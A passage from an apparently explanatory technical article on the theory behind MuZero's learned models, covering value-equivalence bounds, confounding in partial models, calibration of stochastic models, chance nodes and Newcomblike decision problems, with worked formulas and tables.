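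$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi\rVert \le a\,\lVert \mathcal T_\pi^n v - v\rVert + \lVert P_\pi^K\mathcal T_\pi^n v - \tilde P_\pi^K v\rVert + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\lVert P_\pi^k r_\pi - \tilde P_\pi^k\tilde r_\pi\rVert.$$
5. The same gaps appear in both inequalities, so squaring the second and comparing it with the first gives
$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi\rVert^2 \le C\;\mathbb E[\ell^\mu].$$

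The constants are $a = \gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma^n)$ and, if $a$ is at least 1, $C = a(a+K+2)$. Here $g$ comes from an assumption about value errors and is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$, $n = 10$ and $g = 1$, $C$ is about 4,760. An average loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the typical change in $v_\pi$ is below 7. The bound is informative mainly when the loss is zero, because the model then leaves $v_\pi$ unchanged in every state that $\pi$ visits.

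The derivation makes several assumptions.

- The errors are squared differences between plain numbers. On Atari, MuZero uses a different error measure, cross-entropy, and compresses large values before fitting them. Grimm and colleagues consider the choice inessential, but it matters when outcomes are random. Their own implementation compresses a positive value $x$ to $\sqrt{x+1} - 1 + 0.01x$. If returns of 0 and 100 are equally likely, the average of the compressed values corresponds to a return of about 32 instead of 50.
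- The search's values equal the network's values. This is plausible late in training. Earlier on, MuZero improves because its search finds better values than the network does.
- The network's value error in the worst state is less than $g$ times its typical error. If all of the error is in a state that the agent occupies once in 10,000 steps, $g$ must exceed 100. If it is all in a state that the agent never visits, no $g$ is large enough. Grimm and colleagues call this assumption modest, but it rules out large errors in just the places where data are scarce.
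- All the data come from one fixed policy, whereas MuZero's stored games come from many successive versions of the agent.

### One policy, but every recorded action

The bound covers only the policy the agent follows, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that matches all deterministic policies. In the earlier example of the owner who always runs the machine, a model can have the right values for that policy and still predict that repairs never work.

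MuZero's loss is stricter than the bound. If a model swaps the outcomes of two equally frequent actions, its average prediction is still right, so it passes every comparison that remains after step 2. MuZero's loss penalizes the swap because it compares the value predicted after each recorded action with what followed that action.

In an environment without randomness, a model that fits the records as closely as possible therefore predicts the right rewards for every recorded sequence of up to $K$ actions, and the right value for returning to $\pi$ afterwards. If the agent sometimes tries every action in every state, these sequences include every one-off deviation from $\pi$. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted value then does at least as well as $\pi$, by the policy improvement theorem. This explains better than the bound how a model trained on one policy's play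 can help improve that policy.

### Predictions without a target

The argument depends on the agent having tried the actions in question. The record of a game supplies targets for only one continuation from each moment. Ms. Pacman has eight possible actions, so over five steps that is one of 32,768 possible sequences. If the agent never took an action in a given state, no term of the loss depends on the model's prediction for it. The same is true of every action in a state the agent never reached.

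Sequences of more than $K$ actions have no targets either. With $K = 5$, the value after the fifth step covers a return to the agent's usual behaviour, but no target covers another deviation on the sixth. The loss also doesn't compare hidden states with later observations, so it doesn't penalize a fifth hidden state that gives the right value and policy but would respond wrongly to the next action.

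The network makes a prediction in all these cases because it uses the same weights for every state and action. If it has learned from many examples that walls block movement, it will probably predict the same for a wall that the agent has never touched. This generalisation often works, but neither the loss nor the bound guarantees it. The network could predict almost anything for an action whose effects are unlike any in the records.

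Schrittwieser and colleagues found indirect evidence that generalisation works better in some games than in others. They trained MuZero at Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with up to 10 seconds. It still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules, although such long searches presumably go well beyond five moves. On Atari, where training used 50 simulations per move, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. Playing strength is a crude measure of model accuracy, since the policy prior steers the search away from unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues found larger errors for policies further from the one that collected the data.

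### Exploration, replay and re-analysis

MuZero makes its training data more varied partly by adding randomness to its choice of moves. In board games, it adds noise to the policy prior at the root, so that its search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. On Atari, it samples each move it plays with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the number of times the search visited that move and $T$ is a temperature that falls during training.

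Suppose a search visits one action 45 times and another 5 times. In the first half of training, with $T = 1$, the agent takes the second action 10% of the time. In the next quarter, with $T = ½$, it does so 1.2% of the time, and in the last quarter, with $T = ¼$, only 0.015% of the time. By then, its new records contain very little about the actions its search visits less often.

Stored games preserve some of the earlier variety, including actions that the current agent would avoid. MuZero keeps the most recent million games for board games and 125,000 sequences of 200 moves (25 million moves) for Atari. However, the value target for an old game starts with $n$ rewards earned under an older policy, so it reflects a mixture of old and new behaviour.

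MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, reruns the search on old positions with the latest network. This updates the policy targets and the value at the end of the $n$ rewards, but the recorded actions and rewards stay the same. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median score of 731% of human performance on the 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on a similar amount of data. This shows that the method uses limited data well, but it reveals little about actions missing from the records, since re-analysis adds none.

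Some later agents also train the predicted hidden state to match the hidden state computed from the next real observation. Voelcker and colleagues explain that this lets a model learn meaningful transitions while its value function is still poor. Matching the states also makes the model more likely to respond correctly to actions after the end of the training sequence, because its imagined states resemble the states from which training sequences start.

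### Training on the values of past policies

Since the guarantee of optimal planning needs many policies, Grimm and colleagues modified MuZero to train on more than one. They periodically stored the parts of the network that turn a hidden state into a value and a policy, and kept 128 of these past versions. They also added a loss that trained the model's hidden states to give the right values for the past policies. The rewards came from the current agent's play, so they used V-trace to correct for the difference between the current policy and the old one.

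They compared this version with an ordinary one on the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game and three runs of each. Neither version used stored games, which would have brought in past policies in another way. The modified agent had a higher median score relative to humans, and did better in 32 games, worse in 21 and equally well in four. In Seaquest it scored 141,725 against the ordinary version's 27,530, but in Wizard of Wor it scored 54,093 against 79,425. A statistical test across all the games gave $p = 0.044$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

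This modestly supports training on more policies. The researchers didn't measure whether the model became more accurate, and extra prediction tasks can help a network in other ways, such as by improving its hidden states. The modification also can't supply missing data, because V-trace only reweights recorded outcomes. If the current agent never takes an action, the extra loss contains no information about that action's effects, even if an old policy took it often.

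### Recorded actions in a random environment

Step 1 of the derivation has a further problem when the environment is random. It treats the model's average prediction as if the agent had followed $\pi$ inside the model, choosing each action based on the imagined state. But in training, the model receives actions that the agent chose based on the real state. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where an accurate model's imagined state corresponds to the real one. When the environment is random, the imagined state may no longer correspond to the real one from the second action on.

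Suppose an owner repairs the machine only when it is worn, and runs a working machine today. Tomorrow the machine is equally likely to be working or worn. A perfect model that samples its outcomes assigns the same probabilities, but its sample is independent of the real outcome. The table gives the machine's expected value after the second action, using this policy's true values of 6.4 and 3.2.

| Recorded second action | Model drew "working" | Model drew "worn" |
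|---|---|---|
| Run (the real machine was working) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Repair (the real machine was worn) | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In the model, an owner with this policy would run a working machine and repair a worn one, which gives an average of 5.6, the true figure. But in training all four combinations are equally likely and average 5.2, so the identity in step 1 fails even for a perfect model.

One way to make the identity hold is to use the policy prior as the policy inside the model. Training fits the prior to the average probabilities of the next action given the earlier ones, so the model values the agent's behaviour correctly on average over all the records. But because the hidden state is deterministic, the prior depends only on the starting observations and the earlier actions, whereas the real owner looks at the machine before choosing. The owner's recorded choice also reveals something about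 the machine's condition, which can distort MuZero's predictions in other ways.

Randomness also limits what the bound can prove. If the owner always runs the machine, a working machine's value one day later is either 6 or 2. Even the best single prediction, 4, has a mean squared error of 4. The loss therefore can't reach zero, so the bound can't prove that the model is proper value equivalent, even when it is.

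### When the model itself is random

Schrittwieser and colleagues used a deterministic dynamics function and left random transitions for later work. A designer might expect a model that draws a random next state to suit a random environment better. Voelcker and colleagues proved that the usual losses can then select the wrong model, even if the data cover everything and the network could represent the right one. They call such a loss uncalibrated. For a prediction one step ahead, with a value function $V$, the expected loss is, apart from a constant,

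$$\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[V] - \mathbb E_{\text{env}}[V]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{model}}(V).$$

The first part is the error that training should reduce. The second is the variance of the model's own predictions, which penalises randomness in the model.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The table compares the correct model with one that always predicts the better state.

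| Model's chance of the better state | Predicted value | Expected loss | Loss minus the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The wrong model has the lower loss. A planner using it would choose this action over one certain to lead to a state worth 0.8. If the model draws several outcomes for each prediction, training can estimate the variance and subtract it. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this corrected loss is calibrated, and in the example it is lower for the correct model.

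MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and this causes a second error. The loss moves the value of the state the model drew towards the return from the state that really occurred. If the owner always runs the machine, a perfect random model draws "working" and "worn" independently of the real outcome. The loss after that step therefore pulls both values towards their average, 4, instead of towards 6 and 2. Subtracting the variance makes the average value right but doesn't guarantee that each state's value is right. The researchers recommend using the corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard loss for the values.

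An earlier paper, *λ-models* (2023), states the problem more broadly. It describes MuZero as sound for deterministic environments but not for random ones, because the values are wrong even with the correct model. The correct model of a random environment is random, so this argument doesn't apply to MuZero's original dynamics function, which is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues accordingly list deterministic models as calibrated in both kinds of environment and random models as uncalibrated in both.

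They also show when a deterministic model can be good enough. If the states form a connected continuum and the value function is continuous, some state has the average value of the possible outcomes, and the model can move there. In the example, it would need a state worth 0.6. A table with only two states, worth 0 and 1, has no such state, but a network's hidden states can vary continuously. The result only shows that a suitable one-step model exists, and training may not find it. The result also doesn't cover plans of several actions, since a hidden state worth 0.6 might respond to the next action differently from both real states.

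Training hidden states to match the next real observation can also interfere with this solution. In a random environment, the best deterministic prediction of the next hidden state is the average of the possible ones. The value of that average equals the average of their values only if the value function is linear, or nearly linear, in the hidden state.

Voelcker and colleagues' experiments support the theory, but more strongly in some settings than in others. In 1,000 small random environments of 50 states each, the corrected loss, used to train only the model, usually gave the most accurate values, except where the environment was almost deterministic. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models were very random at the start of training. On seven simulated walking and running tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss for a humanoid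 but made less difference for a dog.

Stochastic models also beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. The researchers' explanation is that the value function has a harder time exploiting a stochastic model's errors. These agents used a different architecture from MuZero's and trained their models only one step ahead, so the results don't show how large the effect would be over MuZero's five steps.

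## Later actions that carry information the model never saw

When outcomes are random, the recorded cases in which an agent took certain actions can be a biased sample. If an owner repairs the machine when it is worn and otherwise runs it, he runs it two days in a row only if it is not worn on the second day. Every record of "run, run" then shows a second reward of 4, and a model that receives only the machine's condition today and the two actions learns to predict 4. If the owner committed to running it on both days, the second reward would be 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5.

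The model has learned a conditional prediction, but planning requires an interventional one. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem affects partial models in general and names MuZero's as a notable example. A partial model does not take in or generate everything the agent observes. MuZero's model receives the later actions but none of the observations that led the agent to choose them, so anything that influenced those choices and also affects the outcome is a confounder.

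The first action reveals nothing more about the world, because the representation function receives the same observations that the agent used to choose it. The agent chooses the second action after seeing what followed the first, which isn't among the model's inputs. In a deterministic environment this makes no difference, because the starting state and the first action already determine what the agent saw.

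### Two bears in a forest

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability, and either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0.

An agent that commits to "visit, hug" gets ½·1 + ½·(−0.5) = 0.25 on average. Suppose the data-collecting agent hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. Then nine out of ten recorded hugs were of teddies, so the model learns a value of 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−0.5) = 0.85 for "visit, hug". A planner that uses this model leaves home, although even the best policy in the forest gets only 0.5 on average.

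To write the two predictions as formulas, let $s$ be the starting state, $a_1$ the first action, $s'$ the state that follows (here, which bear appears) and $a_2$ the second action. The behaviour policy is $\pi$. The model learns the conditional prediction

$$p(r\mid s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_{s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s,a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid s')}{\sum_{s''}p(s''\mid s,a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid s'')}\;p(r\mid s',a_2),$$

while the interventional prediction is

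$$p(r\mid s,do(a_1),do(a_2))=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_1)\,p(r\mid s',a_2).$$

The fraction in the first formula is the probability of each bear given that the agent chose to hug it. The second formula uses the probability of meeting each bear, and the behaviour policy doesn't appear in it.

The loss determines this answer, but sets it to the wrong value. With a squared error, predicting 0.85 for "visit, hug" gives an average loss of about 0.20, while the correct interventional value of 0.25 gives 0.56. More data of the same kind only bring the prediction closer to 0.85.

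Experience doesn't correct this optimism either. When the agent reaches the forest, it sees the bear, and the model starts again from that observation. The model then correctly predicts the result of a hug, so the agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. In the new records, hugs again usually turn out well, and the agent keeps going to the forest for 0.5 when it could have 0.6 at home.

### Why the bias grows with skill

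Subtracting the second formula from the first, and averaging over rewards, gives the size of the error:

$$\text{learned value} - \text{interventional value} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\pi(a_2\mid s'),\, r(s',a_2)\bigr)}{\mathbb E\bigl[\pi(a_2\mid s')\bigr]}.$$

The covariance and the average are taken over the states that can follow the first action. The covariance is positive if the agent takes the action more often in states where the action's reward is higher, as a competent agent tends to do. The error is zero if the agent ignores the state when choosing, or if the reward for the action is the same in every state. In the bear example, the covariance is 0.3 and the agent hugs half the time, so the error is 0.6.

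Rezende and colleagues found that the learned values become more unrealistic as the behaviour policy improves. The table shows this for agents that are equally likely to act correctly with either bear, by hugging a teddy or running from a grizzly.

| Bears treated correctly | Agent's real average in the forest | Learned value of "visit, hug" | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.175 | −0.35 | Home |
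| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | Home |
| 70% | 0.275 | 0.55 | Home |
| 90% | 0.425 | 0.85 | Forest |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | Forest |

The planner's choice changes at about 73%. An agent that treats most bears wrongly has the opposite bias and undervalues hugging.

Random exploration reduces the error, but not by much. If a perfect agent replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its choices with random ones, the learned value is $1 - 0.75\,\varepsilon$. The planner would still leave home unless more than half of the choices were random.

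Rezende and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a medical model learns that leaving hospital makes patients healthier. The records would support that prediction because doctors discharge patients who have recovered.

### Fixed lists of actions undervalue looking first

Correcting the bias isn't enough for good planning. The value of 0.25 is right for an agent that will hug whatever it meets, but an agent that looks at the bear first can get 0.5. If staying at home had a value of 0.4, a planner that compared only fixed lists of actions would stay at home and get 0.1 less than it could, even with perfect interventional predictions. A planner using the biased model would choose the forest, which is the better choice here, but only because the model overestimates the value of hugging whatever the agent meets.

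The planner needs the value of a rule such as "visit, then hug only a teddy", so Rezende and colleagues propose intervening on the policy instead of on single actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "soft intervention" for a change to a variable that still lets it depend on others.

A model that generates the full next observation at every step can evaluate such rules. It's also free of the confounding because it takes in everything that influenced the agent's choice. But predicting whole images is slow and hard, and MuZero's model was designed to avoid it.

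The confounding also disappears if the agent collects its data without looking at what happens after the first action. *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (2020) accepts the criticism of MuZero and uses training policies that don't depend on the intermediate states. But according to Rezende and colleagues, such an agent needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting states in complex environments. A model trained this way still evaluates only fixed lists of actions.

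### Adding the intended action

Rezende and colleagues' own fix is to give the model one small piece of extra information at each step. This is a variable $z$, chosen so that the agent's knowledge can affect its action only through $z$. The simplest example is the intended action, which the agent selects before any random exploration. The method has three steps.

1. During play, the agent chooses an intended action and then, with a small probability, replaces it with a random one. It records both the intended action and the one it took.
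2. The model learns to predict the next intended action. Its dynamics function receives the real intended action along with the action taken.
3. During planning, the model predicts how likely each intention is, and the planner chooses an action for each of them.

For a new policy $\psi$, the value of starting with $a_1$ is then

$$\sum_{z}p(z\mid s,a_1)\sum_{a_2}\psi(a_2\mid s,a_1,z)\,\hat V(s,a_1,z,a_2),$$

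where $\hat V$ is the learned value after both actions. Once $z$ is given, only the random exploration decides which action the agent takes, so the action reveals nothing more about the bear.

For the agent that treats 90% of bears correctly, the model learns these values:

| Intended action | Probability | Chance of a teddy | Value of hugging | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | ½ | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
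| Run | ½ | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of the intention is worth ½·0.85 + ½·(−0.35) = 0.25, which is the correct interventional value. The best plan in the forest is to follow the intention, which earns 0.425, so the planner stays at home. The 0.425 is less than the 0.5 that a perfect forest policy earns, because the intention is an imperfect sign of which bear is present. But the agent could achieve 0.425, and if its behaviour improves, retraining raises the estimate. If the agent instead treated 90% of bears wrongly, the planner could still get 0.425 by always doing the opposite of what the agent intended.

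To learn the values of actions the agent didn't intend, the model needs records of the agent taking them. Without exploration, it would have no data on hugging a bear when the agent meant to run from it. With two actions and an exploration rate of 1%, the agent acts against its intention only once in 200 moves on average, so these values may take a long time to learn.

Other choices of $z$ include the policy's probabilities for each action and the agent's whole internal state. A richer variable lets the planner evaluate more policies, but it's harder to predict and makes the search branch more. The intended action has only as many values as there are actions, however complex the environment. MuZero's policy network already predicts something close to it, and the researchers reused that network for this purpose.

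### Testing the repair

Rezende and colleagues call the repaired models causal partial models. They first compared them with ordinary partial models without training any networks, by calculating exactly what each kind would learn from the data of each of 500 random behaviour policies for the forest. The causal model's best plan was always worth at least as much as the behaviour policy, and the real agent could always achieve the predicted value. The ordinary model was too optimistic when the behaviour policy was good, and more pessimistic than the causal model when the behaviour policy was bad. When the agent was also given the option of staying at home, planning with the causal model led it to stay there for every behaviour policy, while the ordinary model's overestimates could lead it into the forest.

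These calculations assume perfect learning, so the bias they show doesn't come from a small network or too little data. The researchers then trained networks on the task. In one experiment, the data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. They trained a separate policy for each model, using only experience simulated by that model. Over 50 runs, the policy from the ordinary model was expected to earn more than 0.6 but earned less, while the policy from the causal model was expected to earn 0.6 and did.

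They also tested the models with expectimax, an exhaustive search that takes the best action at the agent's decisions and averages over outcomes at chance events. With the ordinary model, a search deep enough to include the choice in the forest made a worse decision than a shallower one, which relied on the unbiased value after the first action.

MiniPacman is a small version of Pac-Man in which the ghosts move randomly. A skilled player enters a corridor when it is clear of ghosts, so a partial model may learn that the corridor is safe. Rezende and colleagues trained all the models on data from the same pretrained policy to rule out differences in exploration. The ordinary model led to visibly lower scores than the causal model with both expectimax and a MuZero-style tree search. With the causal model, the tree search found a much better policy than the one that supplied the data. The paper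 shows these results as curves from at least eight runs per setting and gives no table of scores.

The last test used a three-dimensional T-shaped maze with food randomly placed on the left or right. The models generated images, and $z$ was the policy's action probabilities. A trained agent walks towards the food it sees, so a recorded left turn usually means that the food was on the left. Given only the first three frames and the agent's later actions, the ordinary model showed food at the end unrealistically often. The causal model showed it about half the time, which is the correct rate.

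Later in training, the causal model also became too optimistic. The agent's policy had become nearly deterministic, so the data contained almost no actions that went against it. The researchers say that continued exploration would prevent this. They also note that the repair covers only changes of policy, not other changes to the environment.

### Why MuZero suffers less than expected

MuZero did surprisingly well in these random environments, even with the ordinary model. Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees for the forest task and found several reasons for this.

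MuZero's search first evaluates the forest by the value after "visit", which is correct. If the agent always treats bears correctly and 55% are teddies, this value is 0.55. That is lower than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the search is somewhat less likely to explore further. MuZero also averages the results of its simulations, so the correct first value still has a large weight after a few simulations.

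The policy prior can also help. With 55% teddies, hugging is the more likely action in the forest, so the next simulation there tends to try it. The model gives this branch a value of 1, which raises the forest's average to 0.775 and makes the forest look better than home. With 45% teddies, the first value is 0.45 and the next simulation tends to try running, which lowers the average to 0.225. The search would then have to return to this unpromising branch at least twice more, and try hugging each time, before the average exceeded 0.6. Consistent with this, the researchers found that MuZero had less trouble when teddies were in the minority.

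As with the machine's owner, weighting the model's values by the policy prior cancels the bias. For the agent that treats 90% of bears correctly, the average is ½·0.85 + ½·0 = 0.425, which is what it earns in the forest. The error appears only when the search favours hugging more than the agent did, but a search is useful because it can depart from the agent's past behaviour. These protections therefore weaken as the search runs more simulations and looks further ahead.

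### Chance outcomes in the search tree

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, a later version of MuZero whose model can represent randomness because it splits each step into two parts. The agent's action first leads to an afterstate, the situation after the action but before anything random has happened. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after a player's move and before the opponent rolls the dice.

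The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search chooses an action, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome from the model's predicted probabilities. The model learns the possible outcomes from data instead of being given a list. During training, an additional network assigns each next real observation one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate, and to predict what follows once it receives the code.

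For the machine, one code could mean that it kept working and another that it wore out. The model could then predict a reward of 4 for running it again after the first code and 1 after the second. In the forest, separate codes for the two bears would remove the confounding and let the planner choose a different action for each. The planner would then correctly value a visit at 0.5 and stay at home.

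This works only if the codes distinguish everything that affects both the agent's next choice and the outcome. If one code covered both bears, a model trained on the 90% agent's data would again learn 0.85 for a hug. Rezende and colleagues describe a similar problem with a version of their method that sorts observations into clusters. They warn that a cluster may not contain enough information to remove the bias, and that an observation with many irrelevant details may require an unrealistic number of clusters.

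In simple games, the codes seem to capture the randomness well. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post about Stochastic MuZero, reports that the model learned 21 outcomes for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and used only one for Go, which has no randomness. Stochastic MuZero matched ordinary MuZero at Go. With a much smaller search, it also beat the Grandmaster setting of the backgammon program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per search.

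In 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move, Stochastic MuZero did much better than ordinary MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning methods. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* describes a similar search over actions and learned codes. This search clearly beat a version of MuZero trained on stored games when both treated chess as a random environment.

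These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the confounding. A 2048 player sees each new tile before choosing the next move, so MuZero's later predictions should be biased in the way the theory describes. But ordinary MuZero also can't plan a different reply for each place the new tile might appear, and chance nodes solve that problem too. Rezende and colleagues' comparison on MiniPacman, where all the models learned from the same data, is better evidence about the bias itself.

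Chance nodes have since become a standard extension. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) presents the same split between actions and chance for the AlphaZero family. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes ordinary MuZero as strongest in deterministic or nearly deterministic environments.

### Is online learning already causal?

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, seem to contradict this account. They claim that an agent learning from its own actions faces no confounding, because its choices depended only on its own observations and beliefs, all of which it can access. When a prediction conditions on all the direct causes of an action, the conditional and interventional predictions are equal.

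Their example is a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured. Each is independently healthy with probability ½. The player knows his own health, and when he's healthy and close to the goal, his shots score half the time, whether he chooses to shoot or someone makes him.

Suppose a coach can't see whether a player is injured. In the coach's records, the player's shots score half the time, but only because he never shoots when injured. If the coach told him to shoot whenever he was close to the goal, he would score only a quarter of the time. Schulte and Poupart therefore expect confounding mainly when an agent learns from another agent's records and can't see everything that agent saw.

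Schulte and Poupart's theorem is correct, and Rezende and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it, because Schulte and Poupart's predictions take the current observation into account at every step. In the forest example, such a model would receive an observation of which bear was present, so it would correctly predict 1 for hugging a teddy and −0.5 for hugging a grizzly. MuZero's model receives no observations after the start, so for later actions it is in the coach's position, even though all the data come from the agent's own play.

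Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, base their analysis on whether the learning agent could carry out the policy that produced the data. MuZero's agent could, since it produced the data itself. But the policy "hug only teddies" can't be followed inside the model, because the imagined forest contains no sign of which bear is there. Applying the test to the model at each imagined step, rather than to the agent as a whole, gives the same result as Rezende and colleagues found, that the first action is not confounded but later actions can be.

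The two accounts also differ on the use of intended actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) discuss a proposal that an agent should consider its own intention before acting. For example, a gambler's wish to place a risky bet may be a sign that he's drunk. They think considering intentions is unlikely to help a computer program, whose inputs are known. That is reasonable for the action the agent is about to take, because its observations already include any information the agent could get from its intention. But the model has no such observation for an action two steps ahead, and a predicted intention can supply some of the missing information.

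## When rewards depend on the agent's own policy

A model that receives everything the agent observes no longer confuses a hug with the presence of a teddy bear. It can still fail if rewards or transitions depend on how the agent chooses its actions as well as on the actions themselves. Grimm and colleagues' definition of value equivalence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the action.

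Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a test car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably do better in the test records, because it prevents accidents and adds little time. But if a company then deploys a fleet of careful cars, other drivers will learn that these cars always give way and will start cutting in front of them, so careful driving will take longer than it did in the test.

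Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ and transitions $T(s,a,\pi)$ depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as the action. If we hold the policy fixed, we get an ordinary Markov decision process, which we can call the environment frozen at $\pi$. A model fitted to one policy's data describes, at best, the environment frozen at that policy, but the planner uses the model to choose a different policy.

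### Newcomb's problem and two ways to score an action

The processes take their name from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, an agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box containing either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

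Causal decision theory scores each action by its interventional prediction, $\mathbb E[R\mid do(a)]$. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box, so the probability $p$ that the box is full is the same for both actions. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better whatever $p$ is.

Evidential decision theory uses the conditional prediction, $\mathbb E[R\mid a]$, so the choice counts as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 900,000 for taking one box and 100,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 for taking both. Taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

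The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to what counts as a proper list of possible states of the world. Causal decision theory requires the states to be causally independent of the action, and "full" and "empty" meet that requirement. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, which they lack.

Causal and evidential decision theory agree about what the agent will find. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that someone who has just asked for both boxes should expect about \$1,000 on either theory. The theories disagree about which number should guide the choice. A planner such as MuZero's maximises whatever numbers training has put into its model, and these depend on how the predictor works.

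### A predictor that knows the policy but not the draw

Suppose the predictor has a copy of the agent's program but not the random numbers the agent will use. It runs the copy once and fills the box if the copy takes one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls such a copy a dependant, meaning a part of the environment whose policy depends on the agent's.

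Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. The opaque box is then full with probability $q$, independently of the action the agent draws. A model fitted to each action's recorded rewards learns the values in the middle columns.

| $q$ | Model's value for one box | Model's value for both boxes | Policy's real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 | 990,010 |
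| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,990 |

The model always values taking both boxes at 1,000 more than taking one. An agent that starts with $q = 0.9$ and plans with this model takes both boxes, expecting 901,000. Once the predictor has a copy of the new policy, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 1,000. Refitting the model doesn't help, because taking both boxes still looks better by 1,000. If training changes the policy gradually, $q$ and both values fall gradually too, but the gap between the values stays at 1,000 as $q$ falls to zero.

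### A predictor that foresees the draw

If the predictor also has the agent's random numbers, it can foresee the action itself, and the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box. The recorded reward is then 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, whatever policy collected the data, so the same planner takes one box. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that this kind of problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, since the reward depends only on the action.

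Both versions use the same search code and the same box contents. The planner behaves differently because the action and the box are correlated in one set of records and independent in the other.

Two earlier results apply when the predictor foresees the action. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that standard reinforcement learning algorithms trained on a Newcomb task reached the "maximum expected utility solution", the traditional name for taking one box.

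Stored data from several versions of the agent can produce the same correlation even when the predictor knows only the policy, because the action is evidence about which version was playing. Suppose half the records come from a version with $q = 0.9$ and half from a version with $q = 0.1$. Nine tenths of the one-box records come from the first version, so the box was full in 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 82% of them, but in only 18% of the two-box records. A model fitted to the pooled data values one box at 820,000 and both boxes at 181,000, so the planner takes one box.

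In general, pooling changes the comparison in favour of one box by

$$1{,}000{,}000\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the records. With $\bar q$ = ½, a standard deviation of only 0.016 is enough to cancel the 1,000 advantage of taking both boxes. MuZero trains on stored games from many versions of itself, so it could easily take one box during training. But if its policy settled down, games with a single value of $q$ would eventually fill the store, and taking both boxes would look better again.

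So far, the agent's reward has been the money in the boxes. Suppose instead that a supervisor who sees only the action scores it by $\mathbb E[R\mid do(a)]$ and believes that the opaque box is full half the time. The recorded rewards are then 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, so the planner takes both even if the predictor foresees its action. In Oesterheld's 2019 analysis, the agent's choices follow the supervisor's decision theory when the score depends only on the action, and the agent's own when the supervisor sees the outcome.

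### What a correct model would be

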